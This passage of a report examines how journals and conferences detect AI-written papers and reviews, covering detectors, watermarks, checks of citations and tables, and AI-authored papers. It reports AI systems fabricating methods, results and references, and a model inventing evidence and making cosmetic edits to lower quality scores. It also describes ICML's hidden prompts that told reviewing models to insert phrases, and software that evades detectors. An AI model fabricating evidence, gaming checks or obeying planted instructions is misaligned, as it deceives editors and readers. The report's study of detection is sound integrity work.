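Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on a harder task. They had each of 23 model versions reduce 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts to key points and then write new abstracts from those points. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then ran Pangram on 400 of the new abstracts from each version. It missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the study. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the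 social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

A flag from Pangram is therefore much stronger evidence that a model wrote an abstract than the absence of a flag is that a person did. Suppose that a model wrote half of the abstracts an editor receives. About 6% of the abstracts Pangram didn't flag would be machine-written if the model was GPT-5, and 44% if it was Muse-Glimmer, which is only slightly below the original 50%.

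To study how detectors go out of date, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors typically caught 99.9% of abstracts from the model version they were trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of a newer version's abstracts in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5 (26.6%) and Muse-Glimmer (3.8%), whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detectors can also fail on older models. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's abstracts.

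A journal can't solve this just by adding detectors, because each one adds its own mistakes. When the researchers ran all 23 together, the detectors caught nearly every machine abstract but also flagged 11.9% of the human ones. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's. The best compromise was to run the 23 detectors with stricter thresholds, which flagged about as many human abstracts as the single detector did but missed only one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

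Pangram retired the version in this study at the end of September 2026, and its replacement may do better on Muse-Glimmer. The same problem could return with the next model whose vocabulary changes sharply.

### How much theory rules out

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection will become harder as models get better at imitating people. Their proof uses the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap that any possible detection rule could achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

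It follows that no detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV. Plotting the highest possible recall at each false positive rate and measuring the area underneath gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit on recall is more useful to an editor. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of the machine texts.

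Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose that some feature appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. For a single sentence, the TV is 0.2. With more sentences, a detector can count how many have the feature and flag the text if more than half do. If the sentences are independent, the figures improve quickly:

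| Sentences | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Enough text will bring the TV close to 1, however small the difference. Real detectors also seem to do better with longer text. The NeurIPS organisers had ChatGPT write ten papers and ran them through Pangram in windows of different sizes. The average score was 100% with the normal windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with about 50.

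The two theorems do not contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to whatever unit a detector judges, and human-written and machine-written papers can be easy to tell apart even if their individual sentences are not. The theorem doesn't establish how large the total variation distance between real human-written and machine-written papers is. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a good detector can exist, but building it requires knowing how the model writes. Longer text helps only if it adds evidence about the same writer. A long paper with a few machine-written paragraphs may be harder to classify than a short one that a model wrote throughout.

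The TV is at least as large as a detector's recall minus its false positive rate, so Nakajima and Mizuno's results give a lower bound for abstracts. Their detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of that model's abstracts with a false positive rate of about 1%, which puts the TV at roughly 0.96 or more. Pangram missed four out of five of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts despite this large difference, so it was limited by what it had learned. The theoretical limit might matter for a model that closely imitated a particular author, but nobody asked these models to do that.

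### Text that people and models wrote together

The theorems compare purely human text with purely machine text, but many real manuscripts are neither. Saha and colleagues created reviews with different amounts of AI help and recorded how often each commercial detector labeled a review "AI", ignoring its intermediate label, "Mixed".

| What the model did | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.0% |
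| Polished a finished human review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded a reviewer's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Wrote a review from the paper alone | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Many conferences and journals let reviewers use AI only to polish their writing. If every reviewer at a conference with 75,000 reviews used AI this way, a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations. The detectors also barely distinguish a reviewer who supplied all the judgements from one who supplied none.

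Karr and colleagues found a much higher rate for abstracts. When they asked an AI model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited newer ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions probably account for much of the gap between 3% and 80%. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the structure, meaning and technical content, and discarded any version more than 25% longer than the original. Karr and colleagues asked for prose that sounded more human-like and did not limit the changes to grammar. An author might reasonably call either kind of editing polishing.

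A model may also add content that an author didn't ask for. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review, especially if the user had attached the paper or had not told the model to leave the content alone. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews from such loosely worded requests as "AI".

Treating "Mixed" as a violation would catch more of this, but would also flag more people who had used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested this on essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers counted GPTZero's "Mixed" labels as AI and accepted low-confidence results, its false positive rate rose about tenfold.

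Rewriting software can make detectors much less accurate. Karr and colleagues ran machine-written abstracts through a commercial program designed to avoid detection, and Pangram and GPTZero then each flagged 4% or fewer. The researchers did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning. Saha and colleagues used software from the same company on reviews, with less effect. Pangram still labelled 44.6% of the fully machine-written reviews "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI". The reviews were longer than the abstracts and the detector versions differed, and either could explain the smaller effect.

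The rewriting software can also make a false accusation far more likely for reviewers who have followed the rules and use it to protect themselves. GPTZero labeled only 3% of polished human reviews as AI before rewriting, but 65.6% afterwards.

### What journals and conferences did with the flags

At the AACR's journals, Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments from 2024. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed using AI, although the publisher required it. Editors rejected manuscripts without peer review substantially more often when they contained AI text, wherever the authors worked. The study examined past submissions, so the editors were probably responding to weaknesses in the manuscripts and not to Pangram's scores. When the journals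 banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then began rising again.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, became the best-known case. The researcher Graham Neubig suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his submission to the 2026 conference and asked for help on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram Labs offered to investigate, then announced that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

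Saha and colleagues dispute the 21%, because Pangram usually also labels a review as fully AI-generated when a model expanded it from a person's notes. Pangram had tested its method on reviews from ICLR 2022 and found that it labeled none of them as fully AI-generated. But those reviews were written before ChatGPT and would have included few if any mixed drafts, so the test doesn't answer the objection.

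ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated this result as only one possible sign of a poor review, along with others such as extreme brevity. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality were to lose their place in future years. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations but lets more machine text through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human.

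ICML, another leading machine learning conference, avoided text detectors in 2026. The organisers hid instructions in each submitted PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The method misses anyone who notices the instructions or rewrites the answer, and it can confuse honest reviewers. NeurIPS also used hidden prompts, and a reviewer there named Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its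 authors had planted them, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. He withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper.

NeurIPS went furthest in acting on detector scores. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. With Pangram's normal settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, which made it less likely that one machine-written sentence would condemn a long passage, and then sorted the papers by score:

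| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had other suspect submissions | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show they had complied |

The organisers had reason to trust high scores. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more. The organisers also had GPT-5.5 edit ten human-written passages in various ways, and Pangram did not flag any passage edited in a way they considered permissible. But with only ten passages, the true error rate for any one kind of editing could be as high as 26%.

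Saha and colleagues' 3% error rate for polished text does not apply directly to whole papers. If errors were independent, the chance of errors in at least half of a paper's 20 windows would be about 1 in 12 billion. But one author's style runs through the whole paper, so the errors may occur together. In the extreme case, a polished paper would be as likely to fail as a single window, and about 30 of the roughly 970 submissions would have failed if every author had used AI only for polishing. That is a tenth of the 301 papers the organisers acted on. Most of the remaining papers' authors must have used AI more heavily, but some may have believed they were within the rules when they asked for the kind of rewriting that Karr and colleagues tested.

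It is hard for such an author to dispute a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a plagiarism report shows the matching source, which anyone can check, but a detector gives no comparable evidence. For the 123 borderline papers, NeurIPS therefore asked authors to show how they had written them. They had to share an online version history with one draft from before they used AI and another from just after the heaviest AI edits. They also had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

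## What can still be checked when the prose is fluent?

Most authors now use a language model on their text, so knowing that a machine helped write a paper reveals little about its quality. Editors can instead check that the references exist, that the numbers could have come from a real experiment, and that the results support the conclusions. These checks work the same way whoever wrote the paper, which matters more now that some AI systems choose the research question and run the experiments as well as write the text.

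### Papers that a machine wrote from start to finish

Human reviewers have assessed three collections of such papers. The best known collection consists of three papers that The AI Scientist submitted to a workshop. These were not typical of its output. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* explains that the system's makers kept only the most promising results at each stage and then picked three finished manuscripts. Reviewers gave the successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6. The makers judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The system's common faults include inaccurate citations and code that does not implement the idea described in the text.

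Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored them all, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Papers whose human co-authors said AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers.

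The largest collection comes from FARS, a system built by the company Analemma. It started a continuous public run on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). Separate AI agents propose a hypothesis, plan the experiments, run them and write the paper, and the system saves the code, logs and results. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system produced 166 papers on AI research in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. They released the weak papers along with the good ones, which makes FARS a better guide than The AI Scientist to what such a system normally produces.

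Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers, on a scale where 6 means acceptable for a leading conference. The average score was 3.17 and nobody gave more than a 6. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6, compared with 14 of the 45 papers with a single review. The scores may be slightly generous, since two of the named reviewers also helped to build FARS.

The reviewers liked the presentation better than the content. They most often complained that the experiments were too narrow to support the central claim, a fault that a hurried reader can miss when the text is well written.

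AI reviewers are not yet a substitute for these people. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, while human scores averaged by paper came to 3.23. At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave submissions an average of 4.23 out of 6, and GPT-5 gave them 2.30. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that its authors had reported only the good results. The AI Scientist's own reviewer predicts conference decisions about as accurately as a second human committee, but it makes different mistakes. It would have accepted 52% of the papers that a 2025 conference rejected. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, one accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected.

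### Broken links within a paper

*Science or Slop?*, which researchers in Seoul and Minnesota released in October 2026, looks for places where a paper's parts do not connect. It uses six measures, each the share of items with a particular fault. If a paper has 20 sections, figures, tables and equations in total, and no other section refers to 12 of them, it scores 12/20, or 0.6, on cross-section references.

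The researchers tested the measures on 390 AI-written papers, 143 from FARS and 247 from Agents4Science. They paired each with a human-written paper on the most similar problem they could find, usually a paper of the same type. Pair accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the AI paper scored worse. The last column shows how many AI papers each measure flags when its threshold is set to flag only 5% of the human papers.

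| Measure | Fault that it counts | Pair accuracy | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, figures, tables and equations that no other section refers to | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| Figure exposition | Material in a method diagram that does not show the method, such as results or slogans | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | Sentences that cite one work without relating it to any other | 79.3% | 44.4% |
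| Evidence gap | Papers with a table of results but no concrete example | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section word for word | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | Claims in the introduction that come before the sentence that best supports them | 58.6% | 15.9% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars | Predictable wording | 68.7% | 23.8% |

The combined measures got 14.1% of pairs wrong, less than half of Binoculars' 31.3%. But editors have to judge papers individually, not in pairs where one is known to be machine-written. At a 5% false positive rate, the combined score catches 27.2% of AI papers, hardly more than Binoculars. If 10% of submissions came from systems like these, only 38% of the flagged papers would be AI-written. Using the cross-reference count alone, without the weaker measures, would raise that figure to 59%.

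The comparison also leaves out the strongest text detectors, such as Pangram, which did far better than Binoculars in Saha and colleagues' test. The benchmark shows that a paper's structure contains evidence Binoculars misses, but not whether the six measures would beat Pangram.

### Machine authorship or poor work

Leading conferences or journals accepted every human paper in the benchmark, but most of the AI papers did badly in review. Human reviewers scored most of the FARS papers below the acceptance level, and Agents4Science rejected 199 of its 247 papers, most of them based only on language models' scores. A measure that only detected weak papers would therefore have picked out the AI paper in most pairs.

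The researchers' second experiment suggests that the measures partly respond to quality. They scored 1,177 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, then converted each score into an estimated probability that the paper was AI-written. The average probability fell from 26% for papers that reviewers had rated 2 to 12% for papers rated 9. In all nine years, rejected papers tended to look more AI-written than accepted ones. Seven of those conferences closed submissions before ChatGPT came out, so machine writing can't explain the pattern in those years.

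Some of the measures may also reflect how particular software works. FARS drafts its papers one section at a time, which may leave little occasion for cross-references between sections. The researchers read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct the structure of 229 Agents4Science papers from PDFs, which could have lost some cross-references. A fairer test of authorship would pair AI papers with human papers that got equally bad reviews, and would include AI systems that write in other ways.

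This uncertainty about authorship may not matter much to an editor. An author who is told that no other section mentions Table 3 can check this and either fix or explain it, which isn't possible with a Pangram score. But a paper can be perfectly connected and still wrong, because none of the six measures tests whether the experiment happened.

### Lowering the score without repairing the paper

The researchers then asked a language model to repair the AI papers. In one version, they gave it a definition of each fault and a list of places where it occurred. The model nominally removed many of the faults but often made the text worse. It cut one repeated sentence along with four citations that the paper needed. It filled a conclusion with cross-references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of them unrelated to the sentence around them. When one paper had no concrete example,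 the model made one up about a falling rubber ball that appeared nowhere in the experiment's records.

A second version, SciSlopHarness, added a check. After each round of editing, another model compared every change with the original manuscript, the result files and the code, and reversed any change that they did not support. The researchers measured how far the revised papers were from the human average on each of the six measures, then added up the distances:

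| Revision | Total distance from human papers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.78 |
| General request to improve the paper (best of three versions) | 1.40 |
| List of faults, with no check of the edits | 2.31 |
| List of faults, with each edit checked against the records | 0.52 |

The unchecked version ended up further from human papers than the unrevised papers were because it overcorrected, leaving far fewer repeated sentences and unmentioned tables than good human papers have. The checked version's distance from human papers was 63% smaller than the best general revision's and 71% smaller than the unrevised papers'.

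Two features of the test favoured SciSlopHarness. It was the only method that could edit diagrams, and a paper with no concrete example received half credit if the lack was disclosed. Without those two measures, the improvement over the best general revision would still be 59%.

This experiment should worry anyone who wants to use such scores to accept or reject papers. Authors could easily lower their scores by having a model make cosmetic changes or invent evidence, and the scores alone would not show that they had done this. The check worked because it could compare the text with experiment records. If an author had fabricated those records, SciSlopHarness would have produced a well-connected paper about an experiment that never took place.

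### References that do not exist

An invented reference is much easier to prove than a broken argument. Language models often invent references by combining a real researcher and a real journal with a plausible title. Guillaume Cabanac found his own study of tortured phrases cited in a dentistry paper as a *Nature* article, though he had never published it in a journal.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team worked with the company Grounded AI to estimate how common hallucinated citations are. They took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, split among five large publishers. Grounded AI's software searched for each reference and ranked the publications by how many serious mismatches they had and how closely these resembled typical AI errors. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications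 by hand, following links and searching the web and the cited journals' archives.

They confirmed that 65 of the 100 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were false alarms, often because the software had misread an unusual citation format, and 13 remained unclear. The precision was therefore between 65% and 78% at the top of the list, and would probably be lower further down.

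If 65 in about 4,000 is typical, then more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 85,000 to 145,000. The true number is probably higher, because the journalists did not check several hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky, and smaller publishers have fewer resources for screening.

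Other counts differ widely. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million papers that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, or about 0.1%. One of the study's authors called the figures "conservative underestimates". Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and never because of the references. According to Mind Matters, another team counted references instead of papers and estimated that 146,900 invented ones appeared across four large repositories in 2025.

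Conferences have shown that they can act fairly on this kind of evidence. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero's software screened more than 700,000 references and flagged about 9,000, in around 1,000 manuscripts. ICLR had at least three people check each of those manuscripts, rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal. An author accused of citing a fake reference can disprove the charge by producing the cited work.

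An invented reference shows only that nobody checked that reference. A co-author of the dentistry paper said that a language model's faulty suggestion had been left in by mistake during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference. Fake references are more serious in a systematic review, where the cited studies are the data. The 2,810 biomedical papers included 79 such reviews.

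The check will also catch fewer papers as AI systems get better at looking things up. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a test of this by Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, with the cooperation of the journal *IEEE Access*. Skuse first used free chatbots to write a paper about optics experiments that nobody had done. The STM Integrity Hub identified 12 invented references, and a second tool could not verify 24. He then had FARS run and write up a computational study on a similar subject, and removed the statement that an AI system had produced it.

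The FARS paper had no invented references. The journal's editor would still have rejected it for relying on too many preprints, and she noticed meaningless labels in its figures that the software had missed. Neither paper reached peer review, so the test does not show whether reviewers would have believed the results.

### Implausible numbers

Somebody who invents a results table has to make up numbers that look like measurements, and current chatbots can help. Even chatbots that don't produce a fake paper directly may offer suggestions that help a user make one, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*.

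Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, looked for differences between real and invented tables in papers on language technology. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with made-up results and compared them with 1,012 recent human papers. Their method separates a table's words from its digits and compares the perplexity of the two:

mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the words

A language model can easily copy the headings and row labels of a normal table, but the digits it invents tend to be unusual for that kind of table, so this mismatch is larger on average in fabricated papers. Huang and colleagues combined it with simpler signs. Invented numbers repeat and rise in order too often, and have fewer decimal places. Real tables also contain more arithmetic relations, such as a column that gives the improvement over another.

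The false positive rate was 5.4% in both of their main tests:

| Program that invented the tables | Recall | Precision if 10% of papers are fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, also used in training | 93.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, not used in training | 21.8% | 31% |

Some text detectors had a similar drop when a new model came out. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables did only moderately better than chance, so careful reading is not a reliable alternative. Huang and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which papers to examine, and say that a flag is not evidence of misconduct.

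The GRIM test, an older arithmetic check that Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, needs no training data. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their total must be a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. There may be an innocent explanation, such as one person skipping the question, but a reader can ask the authors for it. The test is useful only for small samples of whole-number data, and a forger can pass it by inventing the 20 answers first and then calculating the average.

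### Formulaic papers from public data

Spick found papers that each use the NHANES health survey to link one factor to one disease. They would pass all these tests because their data are real and their averages add up. Spick's search identifies a study design, so it has no error rate for detecting fraud, and some of the links may be genuine.

A published link may be due to chance if the researcher tested many links before publishing one. If a researcher tests 100 nutrients that have no effect on a disease, about five will appear to have one at the usual 5% significance level. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% here, would remove nearly all of these false findings. But a reader usually can't tell how many tests the researcher ran.

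If a paper uses public survey data, a reviewer can repeat the analysis on survey years that the paper didn't use. A link that arose by chance has a 2.5% probability of reappearing in the same direction, no matter how many other links the researcher tested. A link that exists because the analysis ignored a third factor, such as income, would probably reappear, so someone who knows the subject still has to examine the study's design.

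Rock-Torcivia reports that James Heathers found about 200 medical papers on Google Scholar that share the same few odd mistakes, including "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes". Heathers suspects that one paper mill sold them as variants of a single paper. Unlike the NHANES papers, these use patient data, so a reader may not be able to repeat the analysis.

### Asking the authors

An editor can also check whether a paper's listed authors understand it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine learning journal *TMLR*, chose ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), one team withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and one didn't turn up.

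Shah spoke to the other seven papers' authors and asked what problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant and which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer these basic questions. He rejected all ten papers.

Shah chose papers that he expected to reject, so his results don't show how common such authors are. A nervous author or one who speaks little English might also do badly. But the conversation directly tests whether an author can take responsibility for the paper. Somebody who used a language model for every sentence and understood the result would pass. A paper mill's customer would at least have to study the paper first. The main drawback is the time it takes editors, which would be hard to find at a journal with thousands of submissions.

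### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes determine whether a result is correct without knowing anything about its author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

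The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anybody could referee by reading. It is written in Lean, a language in which every step is explicit enough for a program to check. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one writes the number as 2k and shows that (2k)² = 2(2k²). If one wrote (2k)² = 2k² instead, Lean would reject that line and everything that depended on it. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, describes further computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that came out on 25 November.

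People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. But they need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are tiny compared with the proof. Errors in the checking program are rare but possible, which is one reason to run independent checks. None of this depends on the base rate of bad proofs, how the author writes, or who submitted the file, so the same file would have passed if it had come from a paper mill.

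Few other fields have anything like this. In machine learning, a reviewer with the code can rerun an experiment and check whether the results match. That would expose invented results, but the experiment may still be a poor test of the claim. Reviewers mentioned badly designed experiments in 64 of the 282 FARS reviews, more than any other integrity problem.

### What raw data would add

The FARS reviews provide the best evidence on what records can reveal. Reviewers had to compare each paper's text with its code, logs and raw output. They formally reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). According to a language model's analysis of the reviews, 22 described methods or comparisons that the system had made up, and 21 described fabricated results. A reader can't tell from the text alone that a program never ran the method the paper describes.

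Tang and colleagues argue that ordinary peer review would have missed these faults, but they had no second group of reviewers who saw only the papers. Reviewers could have spotted some of the problems, such as different numbers in the abstract and the tables, without the records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also examined AI-written papers with and without their underlying files, and concluded that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

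Laboratory science is harder to check because nobody can rerun a mouse study from its files. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment, as Cackowski and Zielske tried to do with the SNHG1 article, but that takes months and money, and a failed attempt may only mean that the conditions were different.

Raw data can help editors detect fabrication. An editor can check the uncropped image of a blot for pasted-in bands, and can use individual patient records to recalculate every average and look for duplicated patients. A forger would have to make all these files agree with one another and with the paper.

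AI has made it much easier to fabricate data that fit a paper, so a match between the two is weaker evidence than it used to be. The FARS records were more trustworthy because the system saved them during the experiments, before it wrote the papers. In most laboratories, researchers keep the raw files themselves and share them only when asked. An editor can then check that the files match the paper but may have no way to tell whether they came from an instrument.

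## Can text carry reliable proof of where it came from?

Provenance is evidence of origin recorded when a file or text is made, so an editor doesn't have to infer the origin from style or content. For text, the main kinds are watermarks, AI companies' logs, signed files, authors' statements and identity checks. These can work well if everyone cooperates, but a paper mill has no reason to, and it can easily avoid most of them.

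### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's operator puts into the model's word choices so that anyone with a secret key can recognise the text. The standard design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes the model choose green tokens more often. Readers don't notice the pattern because the lists keep changing, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a".

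The effect depends on how much choice the model has. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its relative probability by e², or about 7.4. If the model is equally likely to write "shows" (green) or "suggests" (red), the probability of "shows" rises from 50% to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99%, the probability of a green alternative rises only from 1% to 7%. After "polymerase chain", a model will almost always write "reaction", whichever list it is on. A methods section full of standard terms will therefore probably carry a weaker mark than a discussion section.

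To check a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, their share will be close to γ, the share of the vocabulary on the green list, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. The checker then calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number that occur by chance. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. About 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. By the 2023 paper's calculation, a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Researchers still use the same score, for example in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained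 Strength Allocation* (2026).

Watermark checkers have a big advantage over detectors such as Pangram, which have to learn how each new model writes. A checker needs only the key, and its false positive rate can largely be calculated instead of estimated from a sample of old human text.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score gives more false positives in practice than expected. The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, but repeated phrases break that assumption. Suppose a person writes "long noncoding RNA" 15 times in a 200-word passage, and the lists depend only on the previous word. "Noncoding" will have the same colour every time it follows "long", and so will "RNA" after "noncoding". If both are green, they add 30 green words. If half of the other 170 words are also green, the passage has 115 green words and a z-score of 2.1 without any watermark.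 A checker can avoid this by counting each distinct pair of words only once.

Running many tests also produces more false positives. An editor who checked 20 passages of a paper against ten companies' keys would run 200 tests. At 3 false positives per 100,000 tests, about 0.6% of human-written papers would have at least one flagged passage. If editors checked every article published in 2025 this way, and all of them were human-written, they would wrongly flag nearly 38,000. A journal would therefore need a higher threshold for flagging a passage.

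### Google's watermark for text

The best-known watermark in everyday use is SynthID-Text, which Google puts into text from its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). It chooses words through a kind of knockout tournament instead of raising the scores of some words. The key and the last few tokens give every word in the vocabulary a random value of 0 or 1. The program draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, or picks at random if they tie.

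If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in ordinary text. If they are the same word, the tournament adds no mark. The full version starts with more candidates and runs many rounds, with new random values in each. A checker then averages the values of the words in the text.

Each word should appear about as often as it would without the watermark, because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities and the values are random. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked ones.

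### Short, edited and translated text

The z-score grows with the square root of a text's length, so short passages are hard to check. Rewriting makes detection even harder because it replaces green tokens and changes the words that determine the lists. The table assumes that γ is 0.5 and that rewriting reduces the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%.

| Tokens | z with 65% green | z with 55% green |
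|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 |

With a threshold of 4, the checker would detect the mark after about 180 tokens of the original text but would need 1,600 tokens of the rewritten text. A whole paper could therefore keep a detectable mark even if no single paragraph did, provided some of the mark survives throughout the paper. But in one set of tests in *VOW* (2026), a scheme's recall after paraphrasing fell towards zero as the passages got longer.

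Outsiders don't have Google's key, so they usually test copies of SynthID on other models. *SAMark* (2026) set its checkers to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. SynthID's checker then detected 99% to 100% of unaltered marked texts, but only 23% to 59% after various kinds of rewriting. The researchers had developed a competing watermark, which did much better, so they had some interest in choosing difficult tests.

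*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) got far worse results from a version of SynthID in a research toolkit. The detector recognised only 20% of watermarked texts, labelled the other 80% "uncertain" and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unwatermarked texts. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts it had recognised. The paper also cites another study in which recall fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

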